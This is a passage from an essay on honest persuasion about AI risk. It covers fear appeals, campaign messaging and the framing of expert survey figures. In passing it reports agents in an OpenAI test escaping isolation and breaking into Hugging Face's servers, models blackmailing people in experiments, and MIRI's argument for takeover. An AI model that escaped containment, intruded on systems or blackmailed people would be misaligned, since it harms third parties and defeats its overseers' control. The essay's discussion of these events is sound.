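Little research bears directly on this. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, tested three versions of a Red Cross online course on 230 adults in Mexico and Chile. One version contained only the dangers of smoking, drinking, bad diet and inactivity. The other two added practical advice and the benefits of changing, one after the dangers and one before them. The researchers found no significant differences between the versions, but they had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect and could easily have missed a small one. They also cite earlier studies in which the effect of order depended on how distressing the message was or whether people already followed the advice.

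The comparison with the Plan is also loose, because the hopeful half of the health course teaches people how to escape a danger, whereas in a Singularity article it describes what they could gain by accepting one.

Even without experimental results, a writer can work out, up to a point, whether to put the hopes or the risks first. Stating the risks first loses nothing if order makes no difference, and if it does make a difference, the writer should ask why. Patients want to know what an operation treats before they hear about its side effects, and readers may likewise need to know what benefit a risk would bring before they can weigh it. But if the case persuades people only when hope comes first, even after they have understood both the hopes and the risks, then something other than the reasons is persuading them. Campaigners who open with extinction and only then introduce their policy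 can also ask whether their case depends on that order, and why.

### What research on fear appeals finds

*Appeal to fear in health care* traces the idea of defensive avoidance to work by Janis and Feshbach in 1953. They found that people made anxious by a frightening message may stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or protect themselves by forgetting the message and playing down the threat.

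Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, now the model researchers use most, is meant to predict when this will happen. People facing a threat judge how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). When the threat seems high, people try to control the danger if efficacy also seems high, but try to control their fear if efficacy seems low. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoidance, rejection of the message, minimisation and defensive thinking as ways of controlling fear. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* fits the model. Strong fear with high efficacy seemed to change behaviour most, and strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses.

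A larger analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), was more favourable to fear. It measured effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It covered 127 articles and 248 separate samples, with more than 27,000 people in experiments from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Moussaoui and colleagues report its average effect as 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the more frightening material would outscore a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, against 50% if the fear made no difference. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said that fear appeals failed in very few circumstances and that the team could identify none in which they backfired.

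Albarracín pointed out in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that the studies mostly compared more frightening content with less frightening content. These results therefore don't show that terrifying people works better than leaving them calm. She advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

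Researchers still disagree about how much fear appeals depend on perceived efficacy. *Appeals* (2022), an entry in a health communication encyclopedia, concludes from the meta-analyses that they work *only* when perceived efficacy is high, which is hard to reconcile with Albarracín's summary. Moussaoui and colleagues found that people with more confidence in the remedy intended to change more, as the model predicts. These people also denied the threat more, which the model doesn't predict, but the measure of denial was poor, so this second finding may mean little.

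It is also easier to change what people say than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020, and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations with a fear appeal than without one.

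All of this is about health, where people often have more reason to trust the remedy than they do with AI. A smoker can throw away her cigarettes tonight. Someone who fears extinction from AI can sign a petition in a minute, so her self-efficacy is high, but she may reasonably doubt that the petition will change anything. *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) distinguishes messages that don't mention the remedy from messages that cast doubt on it. A candid warning about AI may have to cast doubt, because many of the people giving it think the remedies are unlikely to work. If the model is right, they will be tempted to claim more hope than they have.

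### Whether people turn away from death

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) expect extinction warnings to fail partly because such warnings remind people of death. They work for advocacy and communications organisations and want the public to press for AI regulation. Their argument relies on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their mortality defend their self-esteem and worldview, often by minimising or rejecting what they have heard. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore catch people's attention but lead them to dismiss the warning. They suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk.

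Trippenbach and colleagues support this with general research on mortality, including work on cancer care and advertising. They also tested AI messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk performed worst of all the themes. But a comparison between themes can't show that the subject of death caused this result, because extinction by AI is also stranger and more remote than losing a job, and many people think it unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues propose two other explanations, that people underestimate exponential growth and that they struggle with dangers outside their own experience.

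Some of their evidence counts against the idea. They report that the public reacted with great interest to stories of suicides linked to AI, such as the death of Adam Raine. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with moving public opinion. Both subjects prominently involve death. They attribute the reactions to parents being able to imagine losing a child, and to viewers in 1983 knowing about Hiroshima and the bombed cities of Europe. That is plausible, but if so, the obstacle is that a danger seems remote, and whether it brings death to mind matters little. A direct test would give people two versions of the same AI warning that differed only in whether they mentioned death.

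The paper also recommends vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", after explaining that such stories make people overestimate how common the harm is. A campaigner who followed this advice and gave no figures would knowingly raise fear out of proportion to the danger, though grief over the harm would still be fitting.

### Teaching volunteers to show emotion

PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI, gives its volunteers advice that closely matches the fear-appeal model. Its *Communication Strategy* tells them to show that they are worried and angry, because seeing emotion gives other people "permission to feel emotions". Yudkowsky's basic rule allows this, since the volunteers already have these feelings and act on them. PauseAI also tells them to emphasise uncertainty and not to say that AI *will* take over, which should help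 keep the fear in proportion.

PauseAI then says that dread stops people from acting, so volunteers should inspire hope. They can say that superhuman AI isn't inevitable, and that governments have already banned ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding laser weapons. Listeners can check these examples, so their hope has a basis, but it is less clear how much hope the examples justify. No government expected that giving up aerosol propellants would let a rival dominate the world, but many think something like that about AI. A volunteer who admits this will sound less inspiring, but her listeners will be able to stay hopeful after arguing with a sceptic.

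The advice on responsibility is harder to defend. PauseAI wants people to feel that there are "no adults in the room" and that they need to be the ones to act. It makes sense to feel responsible when you can make a difference and too few others are trying. But a group that tells thousands of people "You need to be the one to do this" can't be right about every one of them. A student who believes it and wrecks her degree over it has taken on far more than her share. The group could accurately say "This needs a lot of people, and you could be one of them", though perhaps fewer people would turn up.

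### "Do not accept"

MIRI launched a more openly emotional campaign in November 2026, with a film made with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. Visitors read that they "accept" that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control, that the companies don't understand how these systems work and keep breaking their safety commitments, and that "this will very likely kill everyone". Each term is followed by the line "You don't have to accept this", and visitors can add their names to a refusal at the end.

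Some of the fear on this page is well founded, because it responds to something that happened. Under the term about control, MIRI describes an OpenAI test in which about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another and from the internet, set up their own message board. About 700 of them then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which stores and shares AI models, and ran their own code there.

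The term about killing everyone has weaker support. MIRI's sources for it include a 2023 statement by AI researchers and company leaders that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The statement includes no probability, and someone who thought the risk was 2% could sign it. Because the page presents its terms as the companies' own, a visitor might also conclude that the executives who signed consider extinction very likely. MIRI does believe something close to this, so its fear is proportionate to its own beliefs, but the statement justifies less fear.

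In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, rcc (2026) raised a different objection to the film, complaining that it says superintelligence threatens everything we love without giving any argument, and that neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence. rcc did not object to using emotion, but wrote that an effective appeal makes people feel bad about something and then tells them what they can do about that same thing. The film makes people feel bad about human extinction, which nearly everybody already opposes, and then asks them to stop superintelligence. Without a link between the two, the emotion convinces people only that extinction is bad.

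Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know from films such as *The Terminator* how AI might kill off humanity. He thought plenty of audiences respond better when emotion comes before arguments. rcc answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots, so the Terminator seems far-fetched to them. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because the absence of adverts suggests few people really care. A purely emotional advert could also remind viewers of things they half knew, such as the Hugging Face attack.

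Herd's defence works for viewers who have already heard the argument, since a reminder doesn't have to repeat it. Biddulph's is weaker, even if he is right about what persuades people. If viewers fill the gap with *The Terminator*, they are afraid of the monster in the pond. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's actual argument. The argument is that AI won't stop at the human level, that systems far beyond it will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. None of this depends on killer robots with a grudge. A viewer who then read *The Problem* might still be afraid, but she would need different reasons. Yudkowsky himself had warned in the Plan against deciding humanity's fate on the basis of bad television.

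One line of narration could have supplied the missing explanation: "They are trying to build something smarter than us, and they don't know how to make it want what we want." Experts dispute whether that leads to extinction, but viewers would at least have known what they were being asked to fear.

MIRI could give another answer, which none of the commenters raised. Its chief executive, whom rcc quotes, says that the public "never agreed to the risks". This complaint is about consent, and it calls for indignation. People can fittingly resent a stranger who exposes them to a serious danger without asking, even if the danger is fairly unlikely. On this reading, the refusal at the end of the website does match the emotion, though viewers still need some reason to think the danger is serious.

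### Hope in advertising

People who promote AI can make the same mistakes with hope. *Max Cameron mocks AI tech bros with fake cigarette packets* (Carter, 2026) reports a claim by Palantir, an American data-analysis company, that AI will cure cancer. Like the invented promise about curing most diseases, this claim states a forecast as a fact. Hope for a cure is fitting if AI might help to find one, but cancer is a large family of diseases that are unlikely to all be cured at once.

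Even if the claim were certain, it would be a reason to support cancer research that uses AI, not Palantir's sale of software to armed forces. Someone who felt better about those sales because of the cancer claim would be in the same position as the person who signed after seeing the photographs. Cameron, an advertising copywriter, responded to the claim with satirical packets in the style of Pall Mall cigarettes. The packets are funny, and they associate AI companies with the tobacco industry's reputation, but they aren't evidence about whether AI can cure cancer.

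AI companies sometimes use fear as well. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes an Anthropic commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. Anthropic itself builds some of the most powerful AI systems, but if the danger is real, it does nothing wrong by mentioning it. An advertisement usually promotes the advertiser, though, and a viewer left frightened of AI and reassured about Anthropic still needs evidence that its systems are safer than anyone else's.

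## Leading with extinction or with nearer harms

A campaigner who mainly fears extinction may notice that her neighbours would rather talk about their jobs, their children's chatbots or deepfakes. These nearer harms are real, and people find them easier to believe in. If she campaigns on them because they persuade more people, her facts may all be true and the feelings she raises may fit them, but her audience will be acting on reasons that aren't hers.

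### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a campaign of this kind. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies which kinds of people respond to messages about AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In a footnote addressed to fellow members of the AI safety community, they write that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They doubt that the same warnings will move most other people.

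Their main evidence is the message test, run in October 2025, in which existential risk came last. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They showed American respondents four messages at a time and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk slightly higher, at fourth out of six.

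The test had no control group, so it can only rank messages against one another. It can't show whether the top message would persuade almost nobody or the bottom one would persuade many people. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

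The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people, some of whom could sign real petitions or give real money. The researchers found no correlation between AI persuasion's effects on people's attitudes and its effects on what they did. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups are a similar reason for caution, because participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

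Extinction also came last in a British trial. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports that the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. These scores aren't percentages of people, since only a little over a quarter of participants signed the petition they were offered at the end. The founder thinks events support the trial's result, because about 300 people joined PauseAI's largest protest while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. But signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest.

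Both tests suggest that campaigners shouldn't lead with extinction, but they differ on what should replace it. Jobs did best in America, where environmental harm wasn't tested, but only moderately well in Britain. A campaigner who followed the results would have switched from talking about job losses in the winter to talking about water in the spring.

Warnings of extinction may fail to move people for some reason other than disbelief. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. If respondents meant what they said, a campaign could convince many more people of the danger and still get very few of them to act.

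Trippenbach and colleagues therefore want campaigners to begin with harms that people already feel, then direct the resulting pressure towards safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and transparency rules. These measures could also reduce catastrophic risks. They compare this approach to environmental policy, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause, though they offer the comparison as a way of thinking, not a prediction.

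### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics worry, conversely, that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms, such as reproducing biases and spreading misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none.

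People who read the extinction headlines believed more strongly that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Regardless of what they had read, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

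This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator with twenty staff has to choose which concern to investigate, even if the public can worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi also report no follow-up, so nobody knows whether either concern lasted the week. Still, given their results, a campaigner who drops extinction from her message can't easily claim that she did it to protect public concern about bias.

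### How long a change of mind lasts

In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares of MIRI talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

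Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

So an hour of argument about extinction can move newcomers, at least those who choose to spend an evening on it. This audience was far from typical, since its median estimate before Soares spoke was about 50%, ten times the median that AI researchers gave in 2023. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Everyone heard the same talk, so we can't tell from the survey whether a talk about jobs would have moved them more. We also can't tell whether they still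 felt the same way a month later.

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, ran a smaller test with even less basis for comparison. He gave 100 people one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and asked whether it had changed their concern. Of these, 79% said their concern had increased. But asking people whether something has affected them tends to encourage a yes, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and family. He found no significant difference between the four texts, which included a list of worried experts and a story about gradually losing control.

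The best evidence on lasting opinion concerns the economy, not extinction. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, and the rest read nothing. The pessimistic statement raised by 6.7 percentage points the share who wanted politicians to intervene, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

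About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups. The smaller sample could have been too small to detect a weak effect, and an American election and the fall of a German government had happened in between. But a campaigner whose message does best in a test should expect its advantage to fade unless people keep hearing it.

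Battiston and colleagues also found that almost 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The pessimistic statement didn't make people more willing to sign, and the balanced one lowered willingness by 3.5 points, which suggests that a fair message can reduce support for a campaign. But the balanced petition drew 52% of the actual signatures, and the pessimistic one 36%.

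Even frightening messages about jobs may have little effect. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but didn't meaningfully change their support for retraining or a universal basic income.

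Ordinary life is also much noisier than a survey. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with a chatbot about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, but opinion moved very little when a chatbot slipped its arguments into people's everyday use over eight weeks. Opponents will also argue back. The research group AI Impacts ran a casual survey on arguments for AI risk, and a commenter noticed that adding counterarguments reversed the arguments' effect. The original arguments may have been weak, or people may just lean towards whatever they read last.

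Together, these studies suggest that leading with nearer harms probably attracts more people than leading with extinction, at least for a while. They don't show that these people stay, or that they come to care about extinction.

### What campaigners advise one another

Some campaigners recommend using nearer harms to introduce the risk of extinction. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* tells supporters to begin with what already matters to the other person, connect it to problems AI is causing now, and then introduce the longer-term risks. One suggested opening compares AI to bridges and aeroplanes, which engineers have to prove safe. This approach is gentler than ControlAI's briefings for lawmakers, but the speaker still raises her real concern in the same conversation. In the campaign that Trippenbach and colleagues propose, a supporter might sign petitions for years without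 hearing the campaigners' real concern.

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* also recommends starting from common ground. It warns against hyperbole and suggests citing real incidents, including deepfake fraud, a teenager's suicide after encouragement from ChatGPT, and AI models that blackmailed people. It calls the move from these incidents to the greater stakes of future systems a "small step", but the step is larger than that. The suicide shows that companies release products with terrible faults, which is a reason to distrust their assurances, but it isn't evidence that later systems will escape control. The blackmail is closer to such evidence, although it happened in experiments with fictional victims.

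The Center also suggests that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing control over one's life, and so connect to the disempowerment of humanity. This may be true for some people. But a warehouse worker who can't pay his rent has lost control in a quite different sense from a species that machines have overpowered, and he may resent having someone explain his own worry to him. Supporters could find out what worries him by asking, and the Center does tell them to listen first.

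Engagious, a firm that tests messages, took the approach further in its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Members of its focus groups in July and August 2026 registered their reactions to a script as they heard it. The most successful version began with jobs, data centres and children, moved on to catastrophe, and finished with regulation. In July, the firm supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and conservatives were unconvinced. In August, it used the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, and listeners who had thought such dangers far-fetched were horrified.

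A real event persuaded people after famous names had failed to, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that evidence matters. But focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it replaced "AI is making people dumber" with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, because listeners didn't think AI was making *them* dumber. It was sensible to drop a claim that people had good reason to reject, but the new claim may be harder to check rather than truer.

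Personalised stories can make distant dangers feel close without changing the subject to nearer ones. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which people used an AI system to create stories about how a policy might affect their own lives, and the risks then felt nearer to them. The paper warns that the same method would work for "real or manufactured risks". Some participants also became so absorbed in their personal predicament that they lost sight of the policy, and the same could happen to parents and workers in a campaign about AI.

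A third guide for campaigners, posted online, has advice for talking to people who think AI is mostly hype. The campaigner should tell them that they are on the same side, because AI should be stopped whether it is a hoax or a threat to humanity. She is then arguing from a premise she thinks is false, that AI is a hoax, rather than choosing among her own concerns.

### Using other people's reasons

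People often argue from reasons that matter more to the listener than to themselves. Suppose a climate campaigner wants to close a coal plant and talks to families who live near it about asthma. Soot does cause asthma, and closing the plant would help. It would be odd to accuse her of manipulation merely because she cares more about carbon dioxide.

Now suppose the company offers to fit filters that remove the soot but not the carbon dioxide. That would give the families what they wanted but do nothing about the campaigner's concern for the climate. If she had told them about that concern, they would understand why she was still protesting, but if she had let them believe she cared only about asthma, they might reasonably wonder what else she had kept from them.

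John Rawls discussed a more demanding case, which he called reasoning from conjecture, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). Here a person argues from beliefs that she thinks someone else holds but does not hold herself. An atheist might try to use her religious neighbour's own scriptures to show him that he can support freedom of religion. Rawls allowed this as long as it was "sincere and not manipulative". The atheist must explain openly what she is doing and say that she doesn't assert the premises.

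Gorin's presidential candidate, who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters, breaks this condition. He might use the same verses as the atheist and interpret them just as well. But his voters think he is vouching for what he quotes and will be guided by it in office, whereas the atheist's neighbour knows that he has to judge the premises for himself.

Rawls was writing about how citizens with different religions and philosophies can support the same political principles, but his condition is also useful in publicity for AI regulation, because a listener who knows which reasons are the speaker's own can tell how far to rely on her. How much the speaker has to disclose depends on what she thinks of the reason she is giving.

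### When the speaker shares the concern

Many people who fear extinction are also appalled when a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, and would want to prevent that even if AI posed no other danger. They can campaign about it without first saying that they fear extinction more, because almost everyone has more than one motive and a speaker isn't obliged to list and rank them for every audience.

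She does owe them a policy that follows from the reason she gives. The death of a teenager is a strong argument for testing chatbots before children use them, but a poor one for a worldwide halt to more powerful AI, because a company could make its chatbot safe for children and keep training larger models. If she wants the halt, she has to explain the danger that would justify it.

Trippenbach and colleagues worry that a campaign about nearer harms could stall at measures such as parental controls, which might "pacify public concern" without giving governments the capacity to deal with larger risks. They may be right that such controls would be mostly symbolic. But if the controls worked, many of the parents in the campaign would be satisfied and stop campaigning, while its organisers would consider the same result a failure. Parents should know about this difference before they volunteer.

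Workers might have more reason to complain. So much investment now depends on AI development that an abrupt halt could cause a recession. The movement could then be asking people who joined to protect their jobs to risk losing them.

Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, so it isn't secret, but few parents look up papers on risk communication, just as few newcomers in 2000 would have followed Yudkowsky's links as far as his Plan. It would be better to tell parents about it in the campaign itself, and one sentence is enough: "I started on this because I'm afraid AI could kill us all, but what it's doing to kids is bad enough." Campaigners who follow the Center for AI Safety's advice to tell people how they became involved would often say something like that.

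### When the speaker thinks the harm is minor

If the British trial is right, environmental harm is the most effective subject, and campaigners who have never worried about data centres will be tempted to campaign on it anyway. The LessWrong founder who reported the trial writes, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." That is fair as a description of alliances, since a farmer and an AI safety researcher can oppose the same data centre for different reasons, each stating their own.

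It is different if the researcher presents the farmer's reasons as her own. Whether that misleads anyone depends partly on what she means by "minor". She may think that a town's water supply matters little compared with human extinction. The residents can still have excellent reasons to protect it, and she can help them make their case without pretending that water is her main worry.

Alternatively, she may have read the figures and concluded that the residents would barely notice the difference. If she campaigns on water anyway, she is trying to make them give it more weight than she thinks it deserves. Noggle would call that manipulative even if every number on her leaflet is correct. It is worse if the residents trust her because she is an expert on AI, since they will assume she has checked that the problem is serious, when in fact she checked and concluded that it is not.

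She could instead tell them, "I don't think this will affect your water much, but I'd like you to help me stop it for another reason." She would probably recruit fewer people, losing those she could have recruited only by misleading them.

### When the speaker thinks the claim is false

A campaigner who believes AI will create more jobs than it destroys, but tells workers the reverse, is lying. She can follow the advice about the hoax honestly, because it asks her only to say what would be true *if* AI were a hoax. She might say, "I think you're wrong about this, but if you're right, investors are losing a fortune, so let's both ask the companies to prove their claims." Rawls calls this reasoning from conjecture.

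Telling the sceptic that they are on the same side is riskier, because he may conclude that she doubts the technology too. They may also want different things. If AI is a hoax, the remedy is to stop paying for it and perhaps to prosecute someone for fraud. A treaty against building superintelligence would be unnecessary, because the fraudsters couldn't build it anyway. "Stop AI" sounds like a shared demand only until one of them explains what it means. A sceptic who thought about it might also decide that warnings of extinction were part of the hype.

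### Promoters and cures

Promoters of AI can also borrow reasons. An executive might want looser rules mainly because they would save his company money, but talk in public about curing diseases. Such promises don't always persuade people. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and its focus groups didn't believe many of the claims about health and longevity. But Engagious was testing that script as the opposition to its own, and a promoter might have written a better one. Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement about jobs and productivity did reduce the demand for intervention.

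If the executive's mother has Parkinson's disease and he hopes for a treatment, he shares the concern and may speak about it. But the rules he wants to relax must be rules that delay treatments. Hope for a cure might justify faster approval of drug trials or easier access to medical records, but it wouldn't justify protecting his company from lawsuits when its chatbot harms a child.

He may instead regard medicine as a sideline. If his company earns nearly all its money from office software, "AI will transform medicine" could be true and still have almost nothing to do with the rules he is lobbying against. He could argue honestly by explaining the connection: "We don't develop drugs, but the firms that do use our models, and this rule would delay them by a year." Listeners could then ask those firms whether that was true.

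If he thinks the cures are decades away, he can't honestly promise them for this decade. He could only say that people who expect them this decade should oppose the rule, and that he isn't one of those people.

Suppose the government offered to approve new medicines faster but kept every rule that limited AI companies without affecting medical research. Patients who had supported the executive to get a cure would have most of what they wanted. If he continued lobbying, they would be in the same position as the families beside the coal plant, and he would owe them the same explanation.

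## Stating probabilities, certainty and caveats

A speaker who describes a danger or benefit also has to say how likely it is, and two accurate statements of the same odds can produce opposite reactions. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, people's preference between a certain result and a gamble reversed when "200 of 600 saved" became "400 die", although both phrases describe the same result. The gamble was also the same in both versions. It offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people, which saves 200 on average, as many as the certain option.

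Psychologists call this equivalence framing. It is harder to object to than an omission, because the speaker hasn't left out anything the listener couldn't work out. Some people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", so that the two descriptions don't mean the same thing to them, but a public speaker will have listeners like that too. The simplest protection is to say both that 200 will live and that 400 will die. Likewise, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% can also say that they see a 95% chance of avoiding one.

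Wording affects experts' forecasts as well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others were given a number of years and asked for the probability. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The combined forecast put the 50% date at 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. Both dates come from the same survey, so an executive courting investors could quote 2047 while a minister calming workers quotes 2116.

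AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys mentions an even larger effect, from another team's experiment. People first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave the odds of human extinction as "1 in X" instead of a percentage. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts points out that only one experiment has found this, and that a researcher who thought the odds were one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good defence of its own survey, but the experiment still suggests that many people have no settled number in mind until somebody asks for one.

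### "Half of AI researchers"

The most widely repeated statistic about AI risk appeared in March 2023 in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the American nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. They had shown the talk to heads of institutions and major media organisations. They said that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct "from their inability to control AI". In the transcript on The Singju Post, they repeat the figure and then compare it to boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it give a 10% chance that everybody goes down.

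The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17%, replied. Each person saw only some of the questions. Three of these concerned outcomes as bad as extinction:

| What the researchers estimated in 2022 | Answers | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chance that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% |
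| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 149 | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 162 | 10% |

Harris and Raskin used the last question. A median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were 10% or more, so their "half" is correct for the people who answered. They kept the part about control. But they left out disempowerment, which narrowed a broad category of disaster to the death of everyone, and they didn't mention that the other two questions had medians of 5%.

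The 10% is also a strange figure to choose, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, and it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so no researcher contradicted himself. AI Impacts suggests that the difference could be chance, or that a more specific story seemed more plausible. Either way, the 5% from the broader question is at least as good an answer to what most people want to know. On the question about overall effects, a quarter of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes no chance at all, and a lobbyist could have quoted that figure just as accurately.

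AI Impacts picked at random the 162 people who answered the question, so the common complaint about the claim, that only 162 answered, wrongly suggests that the other 576 refused. With a random sample of that size, the share giving 10% or more could easily be off by about eight percentage points in either direction, but not by forty. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, 661 people answered and 51% of them gave at least 10%. The claim was therefore right about the half, but wrong to describe the outcome only as extinction. AI Impacts itself warns that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading, because some researchers mentioned other disasters in their comments. Harris and Raskin could have fixed this by saying "extinction or something as bad".

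Television coverage was slightly better. In an interview quoted in *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, the presenter Lester Holt said nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the first question in the table, where the share was 48%, and Holt kept most of the question's wording.

The plane comparison is harder to defend. Aircraft engineers have crash records and test results, while Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A passenger also wants to know the risk of one flight, whereas the researchers were estimating a risk with no date attached. Still, the comparison is right to suggest that nobody would board that plane until the engineers had explained their reasoning.

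### One survey, three summaries

The 2023 survey is the latest in the series with published results. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still describing the results as "coming soon". Someone who wanted to frighten an audience could summarise the 2023 results like this:

> Half of AI researchers say there is at least a 10% chance that we will fail to control AI, with results as bad as human extinction.

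Someone who wanted to calm the same audience could say:

> Two-thirds of AI researchers think advanced AI is more likely to turn out well than badly, and most say people's fears about it come largely from misunderstanding AI research.

Both are accurate. For the second, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% put people's concerns down to misunderstanding "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But 48% of the optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, which makes them about a third of everyone who answered. As in Field's survey, many experts hold both views, and neither summary reveals it. A fairer version is longer, though not by much:

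> Most AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey thought advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. The typical respondent also saw a 5–10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Respondents disagreed widely, and nobody can forecast this reliably.

"The typical researcher" replaces "the median", a term people often misunderstand. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5% does not mean 5% of researchers expect disaster. The range of 5–10% covers the medians for every version of the question. The year matters because AI has changed so much since the survey.

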